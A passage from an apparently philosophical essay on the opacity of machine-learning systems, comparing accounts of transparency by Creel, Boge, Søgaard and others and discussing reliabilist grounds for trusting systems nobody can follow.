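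It is harder to see how anyone could have structural transparency without functional transparency. Creel needs this to be possible, because she thinks Humphreys was wrong to expect that knowing the steps would also mean knowing the algorithm, or "two transparencies for the price of one". But she defines structural transparency as knowing how the code realises the algorithm, and a person can hardly know that without knowing which algorithm it is. Structural transparency could exist without functional transparency only if it meant something weaker, such as knowing what the parts are and how they connect. People have this weaker knowledge of any network whose weights they can read. Below, the term has the stronger meaning, so a list of weights doesn't provide structural transparency.

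Her own cases also overlap. She says that kludges obscure the algorithm, but she classes the ability to trace a failure to one sub-model, which Lenhard and Winsberg found lacking, as a version of structural transparency. A program with a coding error runs a slightly different algorithm from the one its programmers intended, so the cosmologists were also wrong about the algorithm until they found their mistakes. The three forms are best seen as three questions to ask about a system, and a single fault can leave someone unable to answer two of them.

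### LIME and the flu

Creel tests her scheme on two tools that computer scientists built to explain machine-learning systems. The first is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain single predictions of any classifier. It never looks inside the system. To explain why a program classified an email as spam, it makes many copies of the email with some of the words missing, runs the program on each, and records the answers. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those answers, counting copies close to the original more heavily:

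$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big[\, D_x(f, g) + C(g) \,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the program, $x$ is the email and $g$ is a candidate explanation from a family $G$ of simple models. The term $D_x$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on the copies, giving the most weight to those closest to $x$, and $C$ penalises explanations that are too complicated to read. The best candidate, $g^{*}$, is a short list of words with weights for or against "spam".

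For a medical system, LIME's list might name the symptoms behind a diagnosis of flu. Creel gives the example "sneeze, headache, no fatigue => flu", though in the original LIME figure the absence of fatigue counts against flu. She concludes that LIME increases functional transparency, because it shows which parts of the algorithm matter for one decision, but does not increase the other two forms.

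This credits LIME with too much, because LIME uses only a system's outputs, and different algorithms can have the same outputs. Two sorting programs, for example, may work in entirely different ways and return identical lists. Creel partly concedes this when she writes that the original system never builds the linear model that LIME fits, and calls the result an "ersatz explanation". LIME shows how the system behaves near one input, which is useful but less than knowing which algorithm the system carries out.

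The accuracy of that knowledge depends on the system. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten features for any prediction, and it recovered over 90 per cent of the features that mattered. They also warn that no faithful simple explanation may exist if a system is highly non-linear even close to the input. For example, a weighted sum fitted to the four cases of XOR, counted equally, gives both inputs a weight of zero and always predicts 0.5, although changing either input alone always changes the answer. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting procedure has its own sources of uncertainty, so users can't take even a locally reasonable explanation at face value.

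### Dumbbells with arms

The second tool is better known as DeepDream, the name of the code Google released soon after the first images appeared (Olah and Satyanarayan 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*). In *Inceptionism*, the Google researchers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started with an image of random noise and gradually changed it towards whatever a trained network would classify as, say, a banana. The method worked poorly unless they also required neighbouring pixels to resemble one another, as they do in photographs. When they did the same for dumbbells, the pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached.

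Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because the pictures revealed that the training photographs contained too many arms, and so let the researchers remove the artifact. Mordvintsev and colleagues, Creel's source, were more tentative. They wrote that "maybe" the network had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and that visualisation can help to correct such mishaps. They didn't report checking the photographs or retraining the network.

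Her classification is also doubtful, since the pictures do not record any particular run. They indicate what the network responds to in general, and *Feature Visualization* (2017) likewise describes the technique as answering questions about what a network, or part of one, is looking for. That is closer to functional transparency, though the pictures still fall well short of revealing an algorithm. The guess about the photographs is an inference from the trained network back to its training data.

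LIME can support the same kind of inference. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Here the researchers knew that snow was the right answer because they had picked the photographs. The students learned about a flaw in the training data, as the Google researchers may have, yet Creel puts LIME under functional transparency and DeepDream under run transparency.

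### Six cells instead of three

For a system that learns, "run" can refer to either the training run or a later run of the trained network. The other two forms can likewise apply to either training or the trained network. In her footnote on the two algorithms in a machine-learning system, Creel says that functional transparency covers both, and she encourages readers to "add further classifications within each of the three types" where it helps. Dividing all three forms between training and the trained network gives a grid of six cells. The grid extends her account, since she divides only functional transparency in this way.

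| | The making | The thing made |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | Knowing which learning algorithm set the weights, and which architecture and objective the developers chose | Knowing which algorithm the trained network carries out |
| **Structural** | Knowing how the training code carries out the learning algorithm | Knowing how the weights and units together bring about the network's algorithm |
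| **Run** | Knowing what happened in the actual training run, on its data and hardware | Knowing what happened when the trained network turned one particular input into an output |

Process opacity is a lack of the knowledge in the left-hand column, and product opacity is a lack of the knowledge in the right-hand column. We can fill in every cell for the one-weight network that learned to triple its input. On the left, the learning algorithm is gradient descent, the code is a few lines that compute a slope and take a step, and the run is the series of values the weight took as it approached 3. On the right, the network multiplies its input by three, it does so with a single weight, and it outputs 15 for an input of 5. For deep networks, we can't completely fill in some of these cells, and AI developers may withhold the information for others.

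The grid also separates cases that the three forms group together. The dumbbell pictures belong in the top right-hand cell, and the guess about missing photographs in the bottom left-hand one. The Google researchers had designed that network themselves, so they knew a good deal about the left-hand column, but this didn't tell them what was in the right. Arrest records can enter the reoffending scores twice. If developers fitted the software to the records of past defendants, those records are part of how it was made, whereas a new defendant's own arrests are an input to the finished product. To challenge a score, the defendant may need to know about both.

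The grid leaves out developers' reasons for their choices, because all six cells concern what a procedure is and how it went. It also leaves out differences between the people trying to understand a system. Greif notes that writers on AI sometimes treat opacity as a property of the system and sometimes as the situation of the person trying to understand it. Creel keeps the person fixed by setting aside opacity that comes from concealment or lack of skill, although she defends transparency partly by citing doctors who distrust diagnostic software and citizens who want reasons for automated decisions.

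The list of symptoms in LIME's flu explanation helps a doctor, but a full trace of the network's arithmetic would be useless to her, partly because she has no training in machine learning. Any cell in the grid can be transparent to the engineers and opaque to her, and a company can keep any of them secret from outsiders. *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as an ideal, also warns against equating being able to see a system with being able to understand and govern it. For example, a defendant who learned exactly how arrest records had affected his score would still need a court willing to hear his objection.

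## Boge and Søgaard: training and trained network are opaque in different ways

The six-cell grid separates the training of a network from the trained network. Several writers on deep learning have argued that the two are opaque for different reasons.

Lipton came close to this view in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the article with the step-by-step test that Creel rejected. He distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if it passes that test, and decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, is a property of the learning algorithm. The training of linear models has it, because people understand how the loss varies with the weights and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet.

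The one-weight network that learned to triple its input has algorithmic transparency too. Each step moved the weight 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 3, so it will get as close to 3 as anyone likes from any starting value. Adding a second weight is enough to remove this guarantee. If the output is the input times $v$ times $w$, any pair with a product of 3 fits the example, and the starting values determine which pair training reaches. If both weights start at 0, both slopes are 0 and the weights never move. Lipton thought deep learning lacked algorithmic transparency because researchers didn't understand why its training methods worked and couldn't guarantee beforehand that they would work on a new problem.

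The term's meaning has since changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits Lipton with the term but defines it as openness of the mathematical process from input to output, which concerns the product.

### Boge: how a network learns and what it learns

The philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2022 that the opacity of deep learning has two dimensions. How-opacity is ignorance of how a network changes its own function in response to data, and what-opacity is ignorance of what it learned, meaning the features of the data its success depends on. Boge thinks how-opacity is continuous with the opacity of computer simulations, since both come from complicated computation. He claims that what-opacity has no counterpart in simulations or other scientific models.

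His reason is that people start a simulation from ideas about its target, and the program they write contains everything that leads from the initial values to the result. In the equation for a damped oscillator, for example, one symbol stands for the damping and another for the frequency. People start a deep network from data, and nobody decides what a particular weight stands for. Boge calls such models instrumental because they can predict well even though most of their parts represent nothing in particular.

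His main example is a 2014 benchmark by Baldi and colleagues on simulated particle collisions. Physicists describe a collision with low-level quantities, such as a track's momentum across the beam, and with high-level quantities that they calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. With only the low-level quantities, a deep network outperformed shallow networks and decision trees. Adding the high-level quantities greatly improved the other methods but improved the deep network only modestly. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the deep network was already finding that information by itself.

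To show that the two dimensions are independent, Boge cites research that addresses each one separately. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) measured how much information a network's layers carried about its inputs and outputs as training went on. Their data were dots on a sphere, which could have represented anything. Chang and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect a hypothetical new particle and removed information about chosen physical quantities from the data. For one version of the particle, removing the mass was enough to make the network fail. For another, the network kept some of its ability until they also removed a quantity related to the angles of the outgoing particles. Chang and colleagues thus learned what the network relied on without studying how its weights had changed. Boge concedes that many explanation methods reduce both kinds of opacity at once.

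He uses the distinction to separate discovery from explanation. To get from a network's success to an explanation, scientists have to decide what the inputs and outputs mean, establish what the trained network represents, and connect that to a mechanism using other knowledge. Labels on the training data help because they usually come from an existing theory, but in unsupervised learning the data have no labels. Farina and colleagues (2020) found that an unsupervised network could flag anomalous particle collisions even when its training data contained some of them, as long as there weren't too many.

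If such a network flagged a kind of event that no theory predicts, physicists could confirm the discovery by other means and still lack the concepts to explain it. Boge thinks the gap between discovery and explanation could be unprecedented if exploratory research with an unsupervised network produced an unexpected finding that required radically new concepts. Physicists have made discoveries they couldn't explain before, as with the muon, which Isidor Rabi greeted with "Who ordered that?" In Boge's scenario, though, they might not know which feature of the data had set the event apart.

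### Søgaard's test

Anders Søgaard asked in 2024 which properties of deep networks make them opaque. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot explain, in general, why it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it training-opaque if they cannot explain, in general, how its weights came from its training data. These two kinds of explanation resemble two ways a doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms.

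Deep networks have many properties, so looking at them won't reveal which one makes them opaque. Søgaard therefore takes a model that people consider transparent, adds one property and asks whether the model becomes opaque. His two starting points are a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, and a naive Bayes classifier, which uses counts to estimate how common each feature is in each class and combines the estimates as if the features were independent.

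| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: a very large number of weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values on a continuous scale | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: outputs are not just weighted sums of inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality: weights have no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: training on small batches in random order | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

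Continuity fails the test because naive Bayes models use probabilities, which are continuous, and small ones are easy to understand. Nonlinearity fails because decision trees are nonlinear and can also be easy to understand. Søgaard describes a tree that outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders, which is the XOR pattern again. A typical nonlinear function in a deep network is no harder to understand than a tax that applies only above a certain income.

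Søgaard argues against instrumentality by comparing a unit in the middle of a network to a compound variable. Momentum, for example, is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density. Critics could reply that long chains of nonlinear functions, or combinations of thousands of variables, are much harder to grasp. Søgaard answers that this difficulty is a matter of size.

In his view, size makes even naive Bayes inference-opaque. If a short film review contains four positive words and two negative ones, the classifier's positive label is easy to explain. As reviews get longer, the number of relevant words exceeds what a person can keep in mind. But size does not make the classifier training-opaque, because each estimate is a simple statistic. If 400 of 1,000 positive reviews contain the word "good", the estimate is 0.4, regardless of the order in which they are counted.

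The order of the examples does matter when training is incremental. Suppose a network has one weight, which starts at 0 and is also its output. It trains on two examples, whose right answers are 2 and 4, and each step moves the weight halfway to the right answer. If the 2 comes first, the weight goes to 1 and then to 2.5. If the 4 comes first, it goes to 2 and stays there. With millions of examples and no record of their order, nobody can say how the data produced the final weights. Søgaard concludes that even a network with two weights is training-opaque.

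He makes an exception for algorithms like ID5R, which builds a decision tree one example at a time but always ends with the same tree. An algorithm would be exempt for the same reason under Lipton's notion of algorithmic transparency, which includes a guarantee of a unique solution.

Incrementality doesn't affect inference-opacity, as Søgaard argues. There is a tiny chance that a network's random starting weights are exactly those of some trained network. If they were, the two networks would be identical, and so equally hard to understand, although one had never seen any data.

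Making a network linear or discrete will therefore not make it transparent by itself. People need a much smaller approximation, and Søgaard compares producing one to summarising *The Lord of the Rings* in a page. A shorter summary is easier to grasp but loses more of the original. Researchers can sometimes remove 19 of every 20 weights with little loss of performance, but in a network with a million weights that still leaves 50,000. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most, are small enough to read but often unreliable. The remedy for training-opacity is a complete training history, which Søgaard compares to a record of everything that has happened in a person's life.

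### Does size matter only for the trained network?

Søgaard's claim that size is enough to make a model inference-opaque depends on what counts as explaining a prediction. Lipton notes that the number of nodes in a decision tree can grow much faster than the length of the path from the first question to an answer. In a balanced tree with about a million possible endpoints, any one case takes only 20 questions. This tree is transparent if an expert has to explain only single predictions, but opaque if the expert has to grasp its behaviour as a whole. The phrase "in general" in Søgaard's definition favours the second reading, but his film-review argument doesn't support it, because a longer review adds factors to one prediction without adding weights to the model.

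He seems to judge training by a different standard from prediction. He denies that people could understand the predictions of a huge naive Bayes classifier by going through its estimates one at a time, yet he calls the same classifier training-transparent because anyone can recompute any single estimate. The best defence is that every review counts equally in training, so one description ("the share of positive reviews that contain this word") explains all the estimates, while no such description explains a prediction in which thousands of words have different strengths.

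This defence works for naive Bayes but not for deep networks, where the change in each weight depends on the others. Søgaard says that the training history gives access to what led a network to its final state. But the full history of a network with a million weights trained on a million batches contains a trillion values. Someone with this record could no more follow the training than a scientist could follow a climate simulation from a printout of every addition. Size therefore adds to the training-opacity of deep networks even if it can't cause training-opacity by itself. Søgaard's test can't detect this because it adds one property at a time. He discusses combinations of properties, but mainly as causes of inference-opacity.

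### Comparing the distinctions

Søgaard classes both inference-opacity and training-opacity under Creel's functional form. This fits inference-opacity, which mostly belongs in the top right-hand cell of the grid, but not training-opacity. An expert can know everything in the top left-hand cell (the learning algorithm, the architecture and the objective) and still not know the starting weights or the order of the batches. Those are facts about the run, and the training history Søgaard recommends would provide run transparency.

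Boge's how-opacity is harder to place. His definition points to training, but he also uses the term for the complexity of the algorithm in general and allows that it may involve all three of Creel's forms. What-opacity is closest to the top right-hand cell, although someone could fill in that cell and still not know what the network had learned. Suppose a small network combines three measurements of a particle track, and a physicist can write down the formula but doesn't recognise it as the particle's mass. The network is what-opaque to her but not inference-opaque.

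This also explains why Boge and Søgaard disagree about instrumentality. Søgaard's example of a compound variable is mass, which scientists already understand, while Boge worries about combinations for which nobody has a concept. Søgaard's "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque could be true even if some small models were what-opaque.

Søgaard also objects to Boge's claim that deep networks are opaque in a unique way. Online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that learn from a stream of data, can be just as large, instrumental and incremental. The physicist's formula also supports the objection, since other flexible learning methods could presumably arrive at it too. Boge's contrast between deep networks and simulations is therefore more convincing than his contrast between deep networks and the rest of machine learning.

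Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, think Creel's scheme is too narrow because it covers only a system's inner workings, and people outside computer science may want to understand something else. A molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation causes a disease may find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism. Neuroscientists who study vision sometimes find deep networks more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something like a brain could perform visual tasks.

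Facchini and Termine distinguish three main forms of opacity. The first, access opacity, concerns a system's structure and functioning, and can affect the training data, the training procedure or the learned model. Data can be opaque because a company hides them, because there are too many to check, because the system learned from an open environment such as the web, or because engineers converted them irreversibly into a format people can't read. The training procedure and the learned model can each be described at five levels, from the overall function down to the hardware. Facchini and Termine apply levels like Creel's to both training and its product, as the grid does.

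Their semantic opacity, which resembles what-opacity, arises when people can't attach a meaning to what a model stores or to the steps of its reasoning. Link opacity arises when scientists use a model to study something but learn too little from it about causes, mechanisms or laws.

| Term | What people do not know | Nearest place in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of algorithmic transparency | Whether training will converge, and to a unique solution | Top left |
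| How-opacity | How the network changes in response to data | Mostly the left-hand column |
| Training-opacity | How the data led to these weights | Bottom left |
| What-opacity | Which features the network relies on, and what they mean | Top right, in part |
| Inference-opacity | Why an input gives its output | Top right |
| Link opacity | What the model reveals about the world | Outside the grid |

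### Is opacity what stands in the way of understanding?

Link opacity resembles what Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about. She thinks this, rather than the opacity of a network, is the main obstacle to understanding the world with the network's help. In Schelling's model of segregation, people move house when fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours are like them. It makes no difference whether someone runs the model on a computer or with coins on a chequerboard. At first the model could explain only how segregation might arise. To explain real segregation, researchers needed evidence that people do move for such reasons, some of which arrived two decades later.

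Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, was trained on the records of about 700,000 hospital patients and predicts diseases including schizophrenia. One of its makers said "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". It was surprisingly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because it relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. The link between what Deep Patient detects and disease is weaker than in the mole network, so it offers hypotheses to test.

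The third network predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it correctly distinguished a gay man from a straight man 91 per cent of the time. Its makers took this to support the theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and orientation. But the network also used grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, and other evidence counts against the theory. Sullivan concludes that this network provides no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

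She accepts that a complete black box, where people know only the inputs and outputs, would be different. But she thinks no deep network is a complete black box, partly because its developers know how they trained and tested it.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart replies that a strong link isn't enough. To understand why something happened, a person needs an explanation, good reasons to accept it and the ability to reason with it. A scientist who has only trained a network and used it to predict a thunderstorm knows that a certain function leads from yesterday's weather to today's, but she can't tell whether that function contains a law, a cause or a mechanism. Strong evidence that the network tracks correlations in the weather would reduce link uncertainty but wouldn't help her explain the storm. Similarly, Deep Patient's users can't explain why a patient has a disease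 unless they at least find out which parts of the record were decisive.

Beisbart is right about this, and the weakness comes from the design of Sullivan's comparison. Her three networks are equally opaque and differ in their links to the world, so comparing them can show that the link matters but not that opacity doesn't. Only the comparison of versions of Schelling's model keeps the link fixed and varies what people know about the implementation, and in every version they know the rule by which households move. They lack a rule of this kind for a deep network. Beisbart likewise says that the main obstacle is the lack of a higher-level description of what a network does with information about the world, which is close to Boge's what-opacity.

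He does grant that opaque models can contribute to understanding in other ways. Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) ran a machine-learning model of the climate with and without human influences, and it reproduced the observed warming only when those influences were included. This is evidence that human influences caused the warming. The researchers could get this evidence without knowing how the model worked internally, but they had to be confident that it had the correlations right and that no important factor was missing.

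Beisbart doesn't think the problem is opacity in Humphreys's sense either, because many simulations that nobody can follow still provide explanations. Meteorologists know that their simulations contain the equations of fluid flow because people wrote those equations into the program. Deep networks can predict the weather with almost no such knowledge built in, so we can't tell from how a network was made whether it contains an explanation.

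An apparent exception is a network that Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained on the orbits of the planets and used to recover Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

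## Trusting a system nobody can follow because of how it was made

A forecaster who can't use a network to explain a storm may still have to decide whether to believe its prediction that the storm is coming. People often decide to rely on things they don't understand. An airline passenger needn't know how the flight software works if she knows that engineers wrote it to strict requirements, that other engineers tested it, and that similar software has flown safely for years. Nearly all of this is knowledge of how people made the software. Several authors think such knowledge can also justify relying on a network nobody can follow.

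### Computational reliabilism

The most developed version of this view in philosophy is computational reliabilism. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) respond to a sceptical worry raised by Humphreys's essential opacity. The worry is that if believing a result required checking every step behind it, nobody could justifiably believe the result of any large simulation. They point out that mathematicians similarly cannot check a claim for every natural number one by one, so they rely on methods such as induction.

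Their answer adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's comparison, a good espresso from a reliable coffee machine makes it likely that the next one will be good too, while a good espresso from a bad machine is only luck. In the computational version, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The "process" here is the computation, as in Humphreys's writings, so it belongs on the product side. How people made the program matters because it affects whether the program is reliable and whether anyone can tell.

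Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to be able to tell that a method is reliable. A student who learns algebra from a textbook has justified beliefs as long as algebra is in fact reliable, even if he could never show that it is. Durán and Formanek think this doesn't fit science, since it can't account for the effort scientists put into testing their programs. They therefore also require a researcher who relies on a method for checking simulations to have reasons to think that the method is reliable. For example, a run of Schelling's segregation model starts from a random arrangement of households, so its results depend on the program that generates the random numbers, and someone needs reasons to trust that program too. Trust in one method then depends on trust in another, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

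### What makes a system reliable

Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability. The first is verification together with validation, which means comparing a program's results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree, because an error peculiar to one model is unlikely to turn up in all of them. The third and fourth are the history of which methods have worked and the knowledge of experts. They consider expert knowledge weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, and verification and validation stronger because they rest on mathematics.

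Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts what he now calls reliability indicators into three types. Technical indicators include how developers collected the data, chose the architecture, tested the system and handled errors. Scientific indicators cover the theories and expertise used to build the system. Social indicators are the debates, replications and trials through which a community accepts or rejects its outputs. No type is sufficient by itself, and their relative weight varies by case.

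The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses, did badly on the technical indicators. Its software had not been thoroughly tested, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from harming someone. Anyone who knew these facts had good reason to distrust the machine, even without knowing where the bug was.

A system can also do well on technical indicators and still be unreliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces, and measured its accuracy at about 95 per cent. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original result wasn't due to overfitting. Durán still considers the system unreliable, because its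 makers built in no theory of crime. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances that a face doesn't show. People can see this problem if they know how Wu and Zhang set up the task, but not from the network's test scores alone.

Durán's example of a system with scientific support is BenevolentAI, which searched biomedical data and research papers and identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Its developers had built in knowledge about how genes, diseases and drugs are related. Durán imagines a twin system that picks the drug by data analysis alone, and says researchers should believe its suggestion only after comparing it with what they know about the disease and running clinical trials. In the real case, other scientists objected that baricitinib might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the researchers who had proposed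 it accepted that some patients shouldn't take it.

The table lists the main indicators. Its last column goes beyond Durán's own account.

| Indicator | How it supports trust | What someone must know about the making |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program does the calculation its developers intended | Which calculation they intended, and how the code carries it out |
| Validation | The outputs match measurements | Whether the test cases were also in the training data |
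| Robustness | Different models are unlikely to share the same error | Whether the models are really independent |
| History of methods | Methods that have often worked will probably work again | Which methods the developers used |
| Expertise and theory | The system builds on knowledge that has its own support | Who made the choices, and what knowledge they built in |
| Community scrutiny | Critics find errors that the developers missed | Little, if critics can test the outputs themselves |

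Validating a network requires knowing something about how it was made, even though validation only compares outputs with the world. A network can score very well on cases it has already seen, so the score means little unless someone knows what was in the training data. Verification changes more than validation does when the theory is applied to deep networks instead of simulations. A climate modeller can compare a program with the equations it should solve, but nobody wrote down the function that a network's weights should compute. People can verify the training code, but for the network itself they have to rely mostly on the other indicators.

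### Does anyone have to know?

In Durán's 2026 definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable system. Developers make a system reliable by following suitable indicators, but the definition doesn't require the person to know that the developers did so. Read literally, it makes process opacity irrelevant to justification. If a company trained a network carefully and then lost every record of the training, the network's users would be as justified in believing its outputs as before.

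This reading conflicts with the 2018 requirement that researchers have reasons for trusting their checking methods, and with Durán's own description of the view, in which people justify their beliefs by *identifying* the relevant methods and expertise. It also can't help someone decide whether to rely on a system, because she can consider only the indicators she knows about. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people with a stake in a system, including the public, have to assess whether it deserves trust rather than assume that its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. So for any version of the view to guide such a decision, somebody must know a good deal about how the system was made.

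Trusting a system because of how it was made doesn't require a complete written record of the process. Ratti and Graves argued in 2022 that documentation of developers' motives and code is an indicator of reliability. Durán is sympathetic, but replies that complete documentation often doesn't exist and wouldn't guarantee understanding if it did. He says it would leave out the small disagreements, interpretations and unspoken habits that end up in a system. On his account, some of the relevant knowledge is held by the people who did the work, and it can disappear when they leave.

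### What developers should disclose

Reliabilists ask when it is reasonable to believe an output. A person refused a loan may accept that the bank's model predicts defaults well and still want to know whether the way it decides is fair. Other authors therefore argue on moral and legal grounds that people should know how a system reaches its decisions.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. People build software for a purpose and decide that it is good enough for that purpose, so they must have reasons, and others can examine those reasons. He says a system can be understood without following its mechanism, either through its goals and design or through its inputs, outputs and effects, which outsiders can measure. Aircraft design illustrates the first. Engineers may require that the plane always respond when the pilot moves a control,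 and conclude that several motors should drive the same wing surface in case one fails. Someone who knows the requirement can understand why the extra motors are there without tracing a circuit.

Kroll wants developers to disclose how they arrived at a system's requirements and who decided on them. He also wants them to say which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and whether a harmful result would have occurred under every alternative or only under the one they chose. They should also show how they know that the finished system meets its requirements, for instance with tests or an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert. He prefers this to explanations of individual decisions because a system can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Suppose a lender's model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. An explanation might reveal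 that clothing affected a score, but people reviewing the design would ask whether it should have. Kroll thinks they should reject such a model because dressing well doesn't make someone creditworthy.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if people can't grasp its rules, and nonintuitive if they can't see why it has those rules. For example, a lender could publish a short, readable rule based on the time of day someone applies, and applicants would understand the rule without knowing whether it was reasonable. Selbst and Barocas conclude that explaining the model isn't enough, and that developers should also document the choices behind it.

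Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò propose "design publicity," under which those responsible for a system would publish its goal, how they translated that goal into something a machine can learn, how well the system achieves it, and the evidence for this. If the goal and the level of performance are justifiable and the system treats everyone consistently, they argue, its decisions are justified even when some rest on mistaken predictions. Of the three proposals, theirs is the closest to reliabilism because it includes measured performance, but it goes further by also requiring a justifiable goal.

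The six-cell grid has no place for most of this information, since it leaves out developers' reasons. Affected people often need those reasons more than anything else, and a company can disclose them even if it can't interpret the system's weights. But Kroll goes too far when he attributes opacity to power relations and poor engineering rather than to complexity. A doctor can know why a hospital wanted a diagnostic network and how it tested the network without knowing which features of a scan the network relies on. Kroll also admits that some developers apply a learning algorithm to data without thinking about what the result should capture. He calls this malpractice, which may be fair, but in such cases there may be little reasoning to disclose.

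### Old records and new conditions

A system's good record may not carry over to new conditions. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with apparent success in the United States, though journalists reported that many of IBM's claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' judgements. Durán concludes from this that a system may be reliable only in the setting it was developed for.

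The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 is a clearer example. Its engineers reused a guidance module that had worked on Ariane 4. On the new rocket, the horizontal velocity grew past 32,767, the largest number the module's 16-bit format could hold. The conversion to that format failed, and about 37 seconds after launch the rocket began to break up and destroyed itself. The module's good record came from a rocket that flew differently. To foresee the danger, someone had to know where the module came from and what its authors had assumed.

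The second objection is that knowing a system is reliable doesn't explain its errors. The computer scientist Judea Pearl complains that deep learning usually gives the right results, but when it fails "you don't have a clue about what went wrong". Humphreys, who accepted a form of reliabilism, argued in 2020 that one sufficiently serious error can undermine a system's claim to be reliable, however rare such errors are. One example is a face-recognition program that correctly identifies many suspects, then places an innocent person at a crime scene.

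Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. Tests on uncovered faces are an inadequate indicator for a face-recognition program once people wear surgical masks. Wu and Zhang relied on an incorrect indicator, accuracy alone, which can't support claims about who is a criminal. The American program NarxCare was missing a check for pets' medicines listed under their owner's name, so it wrongly flagged a woman for misusing prescription drugs.

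For systematic errors, Durán would attach conditions to the indicators, so that a program might count as reliable only for uncovered faces. Random errors need not count against a system, because they may be bad luck. He proposes telling the two apart by running the system again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic.

Rerunning the system can expose a temporary hardware fault, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. It reveals less about a trained network, which normally gives the same output for the same input, so nearly all its errors will recur. Durán accepts that an exploded rocket cannot be relaunched, and treats Ariane 5 as a case of an incorrect indicator instead.

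His general reply is more useful because it gives investigators something to look for: a check that the developers left out or applied wrongly. It doesn't fully answer Pearl, since finding the missing check explains why nobody caught the error but may not explain what in the network produced it. The reply also depends on knowledge of the process, because investigators have to know which checks the developers carried out. Conditions are also easiest to write after something has gone wrong, and few people would have thought to exclude masked faces before the pandemic.

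Koskinen worries that nobody can answer for an opaque system. She says that some accounts of AI in science, including Durán and Formanek's, deal with opacity and others deal with agency, but none deals with both. The experts in Durán's account can answer for the data, the tests and the design, but not for the step from input to output.

### Seeing black holes with methods nobody can follow

Astronomy shows how scientists might come to trust a computation they can't follow. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world into one instrument, which in 2019 produced the first image of a black hole's shadow, at the centre of the galaxy M87. Its measurements are so sparse that many different images fit them. Algorithms fill the gaps with general assumptions, such as that the image is smooth. The work is slow. The 2019 image used data from 2017, and the team published an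 image from its 2018 data only in 2024 and results from its 2021 data in 2025. Machine learning could speed this up, but astronomers would then depend on methods they can't follow.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that how a system was made can be an acceptable reason to trust it, even if nobody can follow how it works. They start with an easier case, a search for asteroid trails in the archive of the Hubble Space Telescope. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 trails, and researchers trained an automated classifier on the volunteers' classifications. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails in the full archive, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Nobody had to know how the classifier worked, because people had supplied its training examples and experts could check its results.

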